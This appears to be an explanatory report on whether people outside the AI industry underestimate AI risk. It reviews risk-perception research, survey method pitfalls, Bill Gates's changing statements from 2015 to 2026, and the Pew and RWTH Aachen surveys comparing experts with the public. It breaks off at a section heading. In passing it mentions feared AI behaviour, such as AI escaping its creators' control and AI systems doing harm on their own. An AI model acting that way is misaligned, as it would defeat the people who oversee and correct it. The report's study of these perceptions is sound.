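# Do people outside the AI industry underestimate AI risk? Bill Gates's claim and the evidence on experts, policymakers and the public

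## What it means to underestimate a risk, and how surveys measure it

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes serious harm. The harms range from job loss and fraud to mass death or the loss of human control over AI systems, so two people arguing about AI risk may well have different harms in mind. Psychologists use the term risk perception for how likely, severe and worrying a person judges a danger to be. They have studied it since the 1970s, starting with hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and handguns, because voters and officials respond to the danger they perceive, whatever its real size.

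AI has since joined that list of hazards, and researchers, officials and the general public are now surveyed about it. Some people in the technology business think outsiders take it too lightly. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, began to say in 2026 that most people outside the AI industry don't understand how fast AI is advancing or how dangerous it may become. Such a claim is hard to check because surveys measure several different things as "risk", and for most of them there is no known right answer to compare the replies with.

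### Four measures

Awareness is how much people know about what AI systems can do and how fast they improve. An estimated probability is the chance a person gives of a stated harm happening within a stated time, such as a 5% chance that AI kills nearly all humans by 2100. Concern is how worried people say they are in surveys. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the things they care about or vote on.

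Suppose an accountant named Ruth uses AI at work every day and reads about each new model. She puts the chance of extinction from AI this century at 5%, which is high for such an outcome, yet she tells a pollster that she is "not very worried", and she votes on rents and hospital waiting times. Her brother Tom has never used a chatbot. He has seen some headlines about robots and says he is "very worried", but when pressed for a probability he says 0.1%. Tom would score higher than Ruth in a survey of concern but lower in a survey of awareness or estimated probability. None of these surveys would show that AI has no effect on how either of them votes.

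Real surveys have the same problem. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tracks public awareness of extinction risk, asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counted anyone who listed AI, robots or computers as aware. Its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) reports that the share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12%, 15% and then 24% over four surveys. The question has the advantage of not prompting people to think of AI. But someone who knows the arguments about AI well and thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are more likely would count as unaware, so the figure mixes awareness with a ranking of dangers. The organisation also asked for probabilities, and many people who didn't see AI as an extinction risk still gave one, sometimes a high one.

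Awareness and concern affect each other. According to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, people fear particulate air pollution less than scientists' estimates of the danger would suggest, partly because few know much about it and because the danger is chronic.

Asking one risk question can also change the answers to others in the same survey. Meier and Song (2025), in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, gave 1,352 US adults a 13-item scale that measures worry, severity and likelihood separately, plus one general question about how risky the hazard is, and varied the order. On a five-point scale, the general question averaged 4.08 when it came before the specific ones and 3.74 when it came after them. Answering questions about likelihood first also lowered the combined score for severity and worry, from 3.29 to 2.98. The hazards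 were tornadoes, heatwaves, lead contamination and poor air quality, so the effect might be larger or smaller for AI. Still, a gap of a third of a point between two polls on such a scale may be due only to question order.

### Why a gap does not show who is wrong

To underestimate a risk is to think it is smaller than it is. Suppose AI researchers give a 10% chance of some disaster and the public gives 2%. If the true chance is 10%, the public underestimates it, but if the true chance is 1%, both groups overestimate it and the public is closer. The gap between the groups is eight percentage points in either case, so deciding whether the public underestimates the risk requires evidence beyond the two groups' estimates.

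Causes of death offer such a benchmark, because health agencies count them. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimate small frequencies and underestimate large ones. According to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), people in these studies thought that accidents killed about as many Americans as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. They also thought that homicide killed about as many people as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many. Here, underestimating a risk means judging that it kills fewer people than the official counts show, as the public did with stroke, while it overestimated deaths from tornadoes.

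Probabilities are harder to score. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and checking this takes many forecasts. If there is no AI catastrophe by 2100, that single outcome will be little help in judging between someone who put the risk at 5% and someone who put it at 0.1%, because both thought a catastrophe unlikely.

Only some beliefs about AI risk can be checked against outcomes. Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date can be checked within months or years. Statistics on fraud and employment can eventually show whether people expected too little harm, although it is difficult to trace a lost job to AI. Estimates of extinction risk cannot be checked this way. Concern and salience have no correct level to compare survey answers with. Whether voters worry enough about AI is a judgment about priorities, so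 a person who says they do not is making an argument, possibly a good one, rather than reporting a measurement.

### Experts, lay people and nuclear power

The best-known comparison of experts with everyone else is *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979). The researchers asked three lay groups and a panel of 15 experts to rate how risky 30 activities and technologies were. The lay groups were students, members of the League of Women Voters (a US civic organisation) and members of the Active Club (an association of business and professional people who do community service). Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others relative to it, so a rating of 200 meant 20 times as risky as that item.

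The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 hazards, and the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts thought it much less risky than any of the lay groups did, but they rated surgery, swimming, X-rays and electric power as riskier than the lay groups did. The researchers could find technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' ratings followed these estimates closely, with a correlation of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match), while the correlations for the lay groups were between 0.50 and 0.62.

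To the researchers, experts seemed to use "risk" to mean yearly deaths, while lay people also counted other things, so they did not treat the difference between the groups as simply public error. All the groups rated the 30 hazards on nine qualities, such as whether people run the risk voluntarily and whether it kills many at once. Nuclear power was rated at or near the bad end of every scale, as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. The researchers could predict the students' and League members' risk judgments almost perfectly from ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's own guesses at deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' judgments were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

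Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) popularized this line of work, known as the psychometric model. It reduces the qualities to two factors. The first, dread, covers lack of control, catastrophic potential, involuntary exposure and unfair distribution of the harm. The second is how unknown the hazard seems. Dread was the better predictor of how risky people thought a hazard was and whether they wanted it regulated. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) applies the model to AI. If AI follows the same pattern as nuclear power, lay people should rate it as riskier than specialists do, which is the reverse of what Gates describes.

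The 1979 study could not settle whether lay people or experts were right about nuclear power. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were a disastrous one. The Reactor Safety Study, an official US analysis from 1975, put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in a given year. That estimate is not a firm benchmark, because it came from a model built on expert judgment, and an official review later concluded that its error bands were too narrow. Slovic and colleagues argued that vivid, easily imagined accidents can inflate public fear, and that experts can overlook ways in which a system might fail. They had some evidence for the second point. When they gave professional car mechanics a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with several major causes missing, the mechanics were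 only slightly better than lay people at noticing how much had been left out.

### How solid is the expert–lay difference?

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies then available and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, set out the case in more detail. The well-known claim that experts are more accurate rested on a single study with 15 experts, and the researchers had not told its lay participants that their ratings would be judged against the number of deaths. It is also doubtful that anyone can be an expert on mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans at once. The direction of the difference also varied between studies. The 15 experts rated 26 of the 30 hazards as riskier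 than the lay groups did, whereas in most of the other studies experts saw less risk than the public.

Experts can also differ from the public in sex and education, both of which correlate with risk judgments. In a Dutch comparison of views on the millennium bug, 93% of the experts were men and 88% were highly educated, compared with 63% and 41% of the lay sample. A gap between expert and lay judgments of risk may therefore have little to do with expertise. Comparisons of AI researchers with the general population have the same problem.

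Two later studies tried to improve on earlier work. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments of risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) compared life-insurance underwriters with university students and asked directly about deaths. The underwriters did slightly better on several measures, but both groups overestimated the chance of dying from the conditions listed. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) compared 36 experienced Turkish army helicopter pilots with 28 trainees of the same sex and schooling. Across 13 kinds of incident, the pilots' ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the true frequencies, compared with −0.04 for the trainees' ratings. The pilots were clearly more accurate, but their correlation was still low, partly because they, like the trainees, considered severity as well as frequency when judging risk.

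According to Wright and colleagues, experts judge well when the task resembles their daily work and they regularly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters meet both conditions and are very well calibrated. When a hazard occurs rarely or never, experts cannot learn from outcomes and may do no better than anyone else. AI researchers find out quickly whether a new model can do a given task, but they get no feedback on their estimates of extinction risk. Their opinions on the speed of progress therefore deserve more deference than their opinions on the chance of catastrophe.

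### Whom a survey reaches and what it asks

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, as when a pollster draws addresses at random from a complete list. The usual margin of error is valid only for samples of this kind. With 300 people, a result of 24% would have a margin of about five points either way. By that standard, the Existential Risk Observatory's rise from 12% to 15% could be luck, but the rise from 7% to 24% is very unlikely to be. However, its respondents came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid studies, and no formula accounts for how such volunteers differ from other Americans. The change over time is more believable than the percentages themselves. The League of Women Voters and Active Club samples were also convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to reach.

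Researchers surveying experts often have no complete list to sample from, so they must decide who counts as an expert, and that decision can change the results. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) found that toxicologists' answers differed according to whether they worked in industry, universities or government. "AI expert" might likewise mean a university professor, an author at a machine-learning conference or an employee of a company that sells AI, and we have no reason to expect these three groups to agree.

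The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people who estimated the death rate from influenza directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others were told that 80 million people catch flu in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their average was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. Both groups were estimating the same rate, but their answers differed by a factor of more than 60. Estimates of a small probability such as extinction risk are therefore comparable across surveys only if the questions match closely, including in the time window they cover. Researchers often leave out the time window. Only three of the 56 studies in the review *Public and health professional epidemic risk perceptions* gave one.

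Non-response can bias a survey even when the list is perfect and the question is clear. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 200 are worried about AI. The worried ones find the topic interesting, and 30% of them reply, or 60 people. Only 11.25% of the other 800 reply, or 90 people. Of the 150 respondents, 40% are worried, although the true share among the researchers is 20%.

In general, if *p* is the true share of worried people, *r* their response rate and *s* the response rate of the rest, the survey will find a share of *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*). The result equals *p* only when *r* and *s* are the same. Sending the survey to 10,000 researchers would still give 40%, only with a smaller margin of error. Researchers also can't detect the bias from the overall response rate, 15% here, because if both groups had replied at 15%, the survey would still have had 150 answers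 and its result would have been exactly right. If the two response rates were swapped, the survey would instead underestimate worry, finding about 9%. Researchers can compare those who replied with those who did not on traits they know for everyone, such as seniority, country or employer, and weight the answers to correct for differences. But they don't know how worried the people who didn't reply are, so weighting helps only to the extent that worry about AI is correlated with the known traits.

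## What Gates has said about AI risk, 2015 to 2026

Gates has publicly worried about AI since at least 2015, but his view of what the danger is and how soon it will come has changed a great deal. In January 2015, while answering questions on Reddit, he said he was concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought would be good if society managed it well. He expected their intelligence to become a concern a few decades later. He wrote that he agreed with Elon Musk about this and didn't "understand why some people are not concerned".

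The remark resembles what he says now. But in 2015 he was talking about something decades away, and by "some people" he could equally have meant other technologists or the general public.

### Real but manageable: 2023 to 2025

Gates's next major statement came on 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, he wrote that two technology demonstrations in his lifetime had struck him as revolutionary. The first, in 1980, was the graphical user interface, with its windows and icons. The second came from OpenAI, which he had challenged in mid-2022 to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for American high-school pupils. The model also had to answer questions it had not been specifically trained for. Gates thought this would take two or three years, but OpenAI did it in a few months.

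The essay's subtitle ranked AI with mobile phones and the internet. *[Linkpost] GatesNotes*, a summary of Gates's views on controlling AI, notes that he cited books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark on the dangers of advanced AI and asked what would happen if such a system's goals conflicted with humanity's. He did not think the advances of the previous few months had made the problem more urgent. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted the world to agree on "the rules of the road" so that the benefits would far outweigh the harms.

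That same month, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. Gates opposed the pause, telling ABC News in May 2023 that it made little sense to "pause the good guys" while everyone else carried on. But on 30 May he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which called for treating extinction risk from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

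Six weeks later, on 11 July 2023, he published the essay that people now contrast with his later warnings. "The risks are real, but I am optimistic that they can be managed," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Calls AI's Risks 'Real But Manageable'*. The essay dealt with deepfakes, cyberattacks, job losses, biased or false answers and pupils who no longer learn to write. These are different harms from the one in the extinction statement, so the essay does not show that he had retreated from it. Gates expressly set aside the question of a future AI that could learn any task and might form goals of its own.

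Gates gave two main reasons for optimism. The first was that many of the problems had precedents, since schools had coped with pocket calculators and the law had adapted to internet fraud. The second was that AI could help solve the problems it caused. Fortune (2023) mentioned his example of deepfakes, for which Intel had built a detector and the US military's research agency was working on others.

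Gates did not claim in either of his 2023 essays that people outside the AI industry underestimate AI risk. In July of that year, he thought the future was neither as grim as some people believed nor as rosy as others did.

Gates was still optimistic in February 2024, when Fortune (2024) described him as dismissing fears of mass unemployment and predicting a three-day working week in a more equal world. By August 2025 he was less sure of the timing. He said that the pace of AI surprised even him and that experts could not tell whether it would replace human workers in one year or ten (Coacci, 2025).

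### The warnings of 2026

Gates's tone changed in 2026. In January, he ranked an attack with an AI-designed pathogen as a greater risk than a natural pandemic (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*). On 26 August, he published a nearly 6,000-word essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, which asked governments to make AI "the world's top priority".

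Gates described three main dangers. Many jobs would disappear for good, starting with entry-level and mid-level ones. Criminals with few skills would be able to carry out fraud, cyberattacks and biological attacks that used to require experts, and AI systems might eventually do harm on their own. AI companions could also stunt children's social development. He proposed new national and international institutions, a tax on robots and on AI use, and a category of work called "Human Reserved" that machines would not be allowed to take over.

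The essay also contains his fullest explanation of why people get AI wrong. "Many commentators underestimate the extent of the impact AI will have," Gates wrote, and he gave two reasons. First, AI models still make mistakes. Not long ago they could not solve a simple Sudoku or count the R's in "strawberry", so people find it hard to imagine them replacing human thought. He believes researchers are quickly fixing this by building models that check their own work. Second, people compare AI with earlier inventions, none of which could spread so fast or "think and move like a human".

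Gates also wrote that many Americans he talks to don't realise how fast dexterous robots are improving, because much of the advanced work happens in China. He said viral videos of robots dancing badly may add to the confusion. But, as in 2023, he thought some people saw only the dangers of AI, while others saw only its benefits.

He gave a round of interviews the same week. In one with The New York Times, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he explained why he spoke up then. He said AI had improved far more than he expected, and companies were ignoring milestones that they had once said would call for caution, such as AI escaping its creators' control or producing recipes for bioweapons. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shocked him most that year. Programming is the subject he knows best, and he now considered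 the tool better at it than he was in a meaningful sense.

Gates told the paper that people who understood the technology were "very worried" in private, but that few executives would admit it because such talk made it harder to raise "the next trillion dollars". Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reports that he went through the leaders of the largest technology companies and AI labs by name and said, "I don't really know anybody who's not concerned." He also thought that neither US party was "very knowledgeable", and that on the current course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome".

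On 21 September, CBS Mornings asked Gates to respond to President Trump, who had dismissed claims that AI could seriously harm people as a "hoax". Gates said Trump was in the same place as everybody else, who at first ask whether AI isn't "just like the technologies of the past". "Most of society is still not aware of how quickly it's moving," he added, as quoted in CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot*. Of all his statements, this one comes closest to the claim that people outside the industry underestimate AI risk, though it is about their awareness of how fast AI is moving.

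Gates's warnings about AI's dangers also became stronger. In an interview with the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein at the end of September, he said that AI had crossed danger thresholds in biology and cybersecurity early in the year, and called it "insane" to let the industry regulate itself (Constantin, 2026, *'The most dangerous thing'*). According to *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026), he described AI as "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near" and did not think a kill switch would be enough.

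### The letter to Congress

In early December, at a conference run by Axios, Gates predicted that serious cyberattacks would make headlines every week in the coming years. He hoped such incidents would get the United States to "wake up". On 4 December he published *My open letter to Congress about AI*, addressed to the Congress that takes office in January 2027. He warned its members against the argument that AI will change society the way personal computers and the internet did, calling that analogy "totally misleading".

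The letter has seven steps for the first 100 days. Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, lists them all, and Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates urges Congress to regulate AI now*, gives more detail on several:

1. Use AI in Congress itself, to help members and their staff analyse bills, budgets and government data.
2. Pay for pilot programmes in which AI makes it easier to get benefits, health care and other public services.
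3. Create a central body in the executive branch with the power to direct AI policy across federal agencies.
4. Prepare for job losses by tracking them, funding retraining and changing tax laws that favour automation over hiring. Congress should also consider reserving some jobs, including teaching, for humans.
5. Regulate the most powerful models. Companies would have to share safety evaluations with the government before release and report serious incidents. They could not release sufficiently powerful models in a form that lets users remove the safeguards.
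6. Protect children who use AI companions, with age checks and a ban on designs meant to replace human relationships.
7. Invest in AI-powered defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.

The first two steps would spread AI faster, at least within government, and Gates has not turned against the technology. But he wrote in the letter that while he had always wanted innovation to go as fast as possible, "With AI, my feelings are different."

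Gates's position on a pause has changed less than it seems. In 2023 he objected that a pause would bind only those who agreed to it. In the August essay he wrote that he would "likely support" a credible plan to slow AI down globally, but he did not expect one to appear. He has kept his 2023 objection but now sees more value in a workable pause.

### Four claims and how to test them

In 2026, Gates made at least four separate claims about other people, and the evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

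**Outsiders do not know how fast AI is advancing.** This claim is about awareness, so measuring worry doesn't test it. Surveys could instead ask people what current models can do and check the answers against test results. Forecasts would be a better test. If people outside the industry consistently expect milestones later than they arrive, and people inside it get the dates about right, Gates is correct. If both groups are late by the same amount, the error isn't specific to outsiders.

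His own history points towards the second possibility. In 2019 he opposed Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, "You're going to burn this billion dollars," according to Windows Central. He then overestimated how long AI would take to pass the biology exam, and in 2026 Claude Code shocked him. Gates had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016, and few people outside the AI labs had better access, yet he underestimated the technology at least three times.

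**Analogies with past technology mislead people.** The first of two claims here is that AI will not follow the pattern of earlier inventions. Gates's main argument is that when Americans moved from farms to offices, the change took generations and the new jobs needed human thinking, which AI can now replace. If he is right, jobs lost to AI should stay lost even when the economy is growing, and displaced workers should have trouble finding new kinds of work. Evidence against him would be employment recovering in the occupations most exposed to AI, or new occupations growing quickly enough to absorb displaced workers.

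Gates's evidence so far is modest. He points out that employment fell significantly among young workers in the jobs most open to replacement, but not among their older colleagues. He also accepts that cheaper software will create new demand for software engineers, as happened with many earlier technologies.

The second claim is that such analogies *cause* people to underestimate AI. Gates offers no evidence for this beyond his conversations. People might instead use the analogy because they already think AI is overrated, in which case taking it away would do little to change their view. An experiment could test the claim by comparing AI to the internet for one group but not for another, then asking both groups what they expect from AI.

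Gates used these comparisons in 2023, when he likened AI to the internet and found the precedent of calculators reassuring. His account of Trump's mistake also fairly describes his own position three years earlier. This gives the claim some support, because he reasoned from precedent and thought the risks more manageable than he does now, but it is only one case.

**Gates says executives are worried in private but stay quiet.** He is reporting what people told him, which nobody else can check directly. He told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, "I know they're all worried," then limited this to the ones he knows, "which is basically everybody but Elon". Internal emails released in lawsuits would be good evidence, as would an anonymous survey of executives compared with their public statements. If the survey answers matched the public statements, that would count against Gates's claim.

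The strong form of the claim is false. The leaders of three major labs signed the extinction statement in 2023. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned of the dangers so openly that it has put him at odds with the White House and much of the industry, and Gates praises him for these warnings. In his December letter, Gates endorsed essays in which Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed restrictions and safety standards. The title of a radio interview with Gates on 15 September, *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* by Detrow, Ryan and Jarenwattananon (2026), also presupposes that executives worry publicly.

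A weaker version of Gates's claim may well be true. Many executives have said little, and those who do speak may be more worried than they let on. Gates says colleagues tell people who mention the downsides that they are hurting the industry's image while it is raising trillions of dollars, which would discourage them from speaking openly. But a "worried" executive could put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 50%, and could have job losses or a pandemic in mind. Executives talking to Gates may also stress fears they know he shares.

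If he is right about this, it would help explain the first claim, because the public would not have heard the executives' warnings. It would also make their fears harder to dismiss as advertising, since worrying in private doesn't help sell a product.

In August, Gates wrote, "There is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era" (quoted from CNN in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development*). Taken literally, this is too strong. His own essay mentions measures in Australia, Britain and Norway to protect children online, and Chinese rules that restrict AI companions. The White House was also working with companies on voluntary measures, which he dismissed with "No, thanks!"

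Gates seems to mean that no government has a plan covering jobs, security, education and taxes together. In the version published as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), he argued that a labour ministry may understand employment but not safety, while a business regulator may understand market power but not children. His claim would be weakened if a government passed a broad law with funding and enforcement, and strengthened by another few years of scattered rules.

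Neither outcome would show what officials believe. A senator could think AI is extremely dangerous and still vote against a bill because she fears losing ground to China or thinks the bill is badly written. Gates gives such reasons himself when he writes about political polarisation and the geopolitical and economic pressure to go at full speed. The absence of a plan is therefore weak evidence that policymakers underestimate AI risk.

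Two of his forecasts should be easier to score. In the August essay, he expected robots to start competing with people for some physical work, for example in construction and hospitality, by the end of the decade. The other is his prediction of weekly headlines about serious cyberattacks, although scoring it would require deciding what counts as serious.

### Gates as a witness

Gates is a good source on what people at the top of the industry say to each other because he knows most of them. OpenAI's leaders came to his house in 2022 to demonstrate what became ChatGPT. He is qualified to judge whether a machine writes good code. He has less authority on labour markets and pandemics, although his foundation has worked on infectious disease for decades. Wright and colleagues found that experts' skill in one task carries over poorly to another, especially when the task concerns an event that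 has never happened.

Gates's financial interests would mostly give him a reason to play down the dangers of AI. He co-founded Microsoft and sat on its board until 2020, and the company sells AI to businesses and has invested heavily in OpenAI. In the August essay, Gates wrote that he is giving away the wealth he made at Microsoft. In *A big announcement on AI in Africa*, he described his foundation's partnership with OpenAI and the government of Rwanda, which is meant to help health clinics improve care with AI. These ties give him no obvious reason to exaggerate the dangers, but they might make him gentler on particular companies. He avoided criticising Microsoft or any other firm by name in the New York Times interview.

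Gates's reputation affects how persuasive he is, but it has little to do with whether most people know how fast AI is moving. The release of Jeffrey Epstein's emails early in 2026 drew new attention to Gates's dealings with the sex offender, and in June he testified to a House committee for six hours. Gates accepts that his wealth and his years as Microsoft's combative chief executive may make him a flawed messenger. A federal judge ruled in 2000 that the company had repeatedly abused its monopoly. Tech Brew reported that Gates thinks he may now be the "shrillest voice" on AI risk, and wondered whether people would listen.

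Gates's change of mind is harder to weigh. In his favour, he can say what caused it, and the events he names, such as the arrival of AI that programs better than he does, are evidence about the speed of progress. But someone who has been surprised several times may overcorrect, and in about two and a half years he has moved from optimism about jobs to predicting permanent losses. His new view of the speed of progress has firmer support than his view that the overall result will probably be bad, because that result also depends on how governments, companies and workers respond.

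Some critics reject Gates's warning altogether. CTV News expected resistance from the Trump administration and from many in Silicon Valley, who blame "doomer" attitudes among technology leaders for AI's poor reputation. Others in the industry expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys, as earlier technologies did. Gates calls his view "a hell of a claim" and says he is "staking everything" he knows on it, which shows how confident he is but isn't an argument for the view.

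Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, agreed with Gates about the problem in a GeekWire column but called his solution wrong. Gates concedes that a tax on AI use is not the most efficient policy, but argues that work has a value economists' calculations leave out and that a richer society could accept some waste. He has not yet answered several questions about Human Reserved jobs, including who would choose them, how to stop companies from evading the rules, and what would happen to trade with countries that let robots do the same work. A voter or senator could oppose both ideas for these reasons and still agree with Gates about every danger he describes, so opposition to his remedies is not evidence that someone underestimates the risk.

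## Surveys that put the same questions to AI experts and the public

Paired surveys put the same questions to AI experts and the public. The main ones so far have found that the public is more worried about AI than the experts are, just as it was about nuclear power in the 1970s. If people outside the AI industry took the dangers of AI too lightly, as Gates suggests, we would expect the experts to be more worried. But the gap is much larger on some questions than on others, and experts may be more worried than the public about a few harms.

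### Optimistic experts, worried public

The best-known example is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), from the polling organisation Pew Research Center. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024, all from a panel it recruits by sampling home addresses at random. The margin of error was about 1.6 percentage points.

Between August and October 2024, Pew's researchers also surveyed 1,013 AI experts. They listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences from 2023 and 2024, and accepted those who lived in the US and confirmed that their work or research related to AI. Some of the conferences covered business, policy or ethics, so some of the experts may never have trained a model. Nobody has reliable statistics on AI experts as a whole, so Pew could not weight the experts' answers, and the figures describe only those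 who replied.

| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over the next 20 years | 15% | 35% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit me than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI is more likely to harm me than benefit me | 15% | 43% |
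| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans in that time | 20% | 35% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| More worried that regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | about 60% |

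Several of these questions mix risk with benefit. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer but also thinks it could cause a pandemic might say she is more excited than concerned. The question about major harm comes closest to measuring views of risk alone, though respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as major. The gap on that question is smaller, but experts were again less worried than the public, with 46% of experts and 18% of adults thinking such harm unlikely.

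Adults were also more likely than experts to be unsure whether AI would help or harm them (a third, compared with 9%). Among those who did choose, 64% of adults and 16% of experts expected harm, so uncertainty does not explain the gap.

Experts were less likely than the public to expect fewer jobs overall. Yet they were about as likely to expect fewer cashiers (73% in both groups) and journalists (60% against 59%), and much more likely to expect fewer truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%). Many experts apparently thought other work would make up for these losses, since a third expected little change in the total number of jobs and 19% expected an increase. Gates now calls this reasoning from past technologies misleading. In 2024 it seems to have been more common among AI experts than among the public.

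The two groups mostly agreed on regulation. Majorities of both feared that the government would do too little. Majorities also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (53% of experts and 62% of adults) or in companies to develop and use it responsibly (55% and 59%). *What governs attitudes towards AI*, which used surveys of 3,524 US adults and 425 technology workers, suggests why people who are optimistic about AI may still want more rules for it. The more benefit people saw in AI, the more they favoured using it, but perceived benefit did not drive their views on how to govern it.

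The experts in Pew's survey also disagreed among themselves, with 63% of the men expecting AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the women. The gap was much narrower among the general public, at 22% of men and 12% of women. Among the experts, 24% of women and 11% of men were more concerned than excited about AI.

Among experts at private companies, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% of those at universities. The two groups differed more on whether companies would act responsibly with AI. Of the university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that they would, compared with 39% of the company experts.

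### How people weigh risk against benefit

Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany studied how people combine their opinions about AI's risks and benefits into an overall judgment. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, they surveyed 1,100 people who roughly matched the German population and 119 academics, most of them from Germany. They found the academics through their own contacts and through lists of recent authors and conference speakers. To count as an expert, a person needed more than a year of experience in the field and at least basic knowledge of AI.

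Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs" or "AI destroys humanity". They judged how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall (the researchers call this its "value"). The researchers converted the answers from a six-point scale to one from −100% to +100%. A likelihood of 0% is therefore the midpoint between "will not happen" and "will happen", not a probability.

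On average, the experts rated the developments as more likely than the public did (25% against 13%), less risky (19% against 35%) and more useful (15% against −5%). Both groups gave the developments a negative average value rating, −4% among the experts and −20% among the public.

The researchers then fitted an equation for each group that predicts a person's value rating from the same person's risk and benefit ratings:

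- Experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Among experts who see the same benefit in AI, the equation predicts that one who rates the risk 10 points higher will rate AI's value about 2 points lower. Among the public, the difference is 3.6 points. Benefit weighs about three times as much as risk for experts and twice as much for the public, so the researchers concluded that experts discount risk more heavily.

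But experts feel better about AI because they see less risk and more benefit, not because they weigh the two differently. Putting the public's average ratings (34.7% for risk and −5.2% for benefit) into the experts' equation gives a value of −20%, which is the public's actual score. The difference in weights is also less certain than it looks. When the researchers averaged ratings by statement instead of by person, risk had almost the same weight in both groups (−0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public).

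Experts rated the risk higher than the public did for 17 of the 71 statements. Several of these concern what people and institutions might do with AI. Experts saw more risk in AI that favours certain groups (62% against 38% for the public), writes news on its own (70% against 50%), watches how people behave in public (62% against 46%) or helps criminals (78% against 68%). The public saw more risk in AI that drives cars (36% against −11% for experts), decides on medical treatment (46% against 13%) or escapes human control (57% against 44%).

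Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so a difference of less than about 25 points on any one statement could easily be due to chance. All 17 reversals are smaller than that. The likelihood ratings provide firmer evidence. Experts were far more confident than the public that AI would favour certain groups (67% against 13%) and that it would *not* destroy humanity (−76% against −20%).

Some of the ratings are hard to take at face value. The German public rated the destruction of humanity as less risky than AI that monitors people's private lives (42% against 67%), which makes sense only if they let the low likelihood of extinction lower their risk rating. They also rated its value at −43%, while the academic experts rated it at −81%. That gap probably reflects how the public answered the survey rather than less concern about extinction. Many of them likely avoided the ends of the scale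 or answered quickly, since half finished the survey, which asked for 75 ratings, in under ten minutes. The comparison between the groups is more useful for broad patterns than for the most extreme scenarios.

### Which harms researchers worry about

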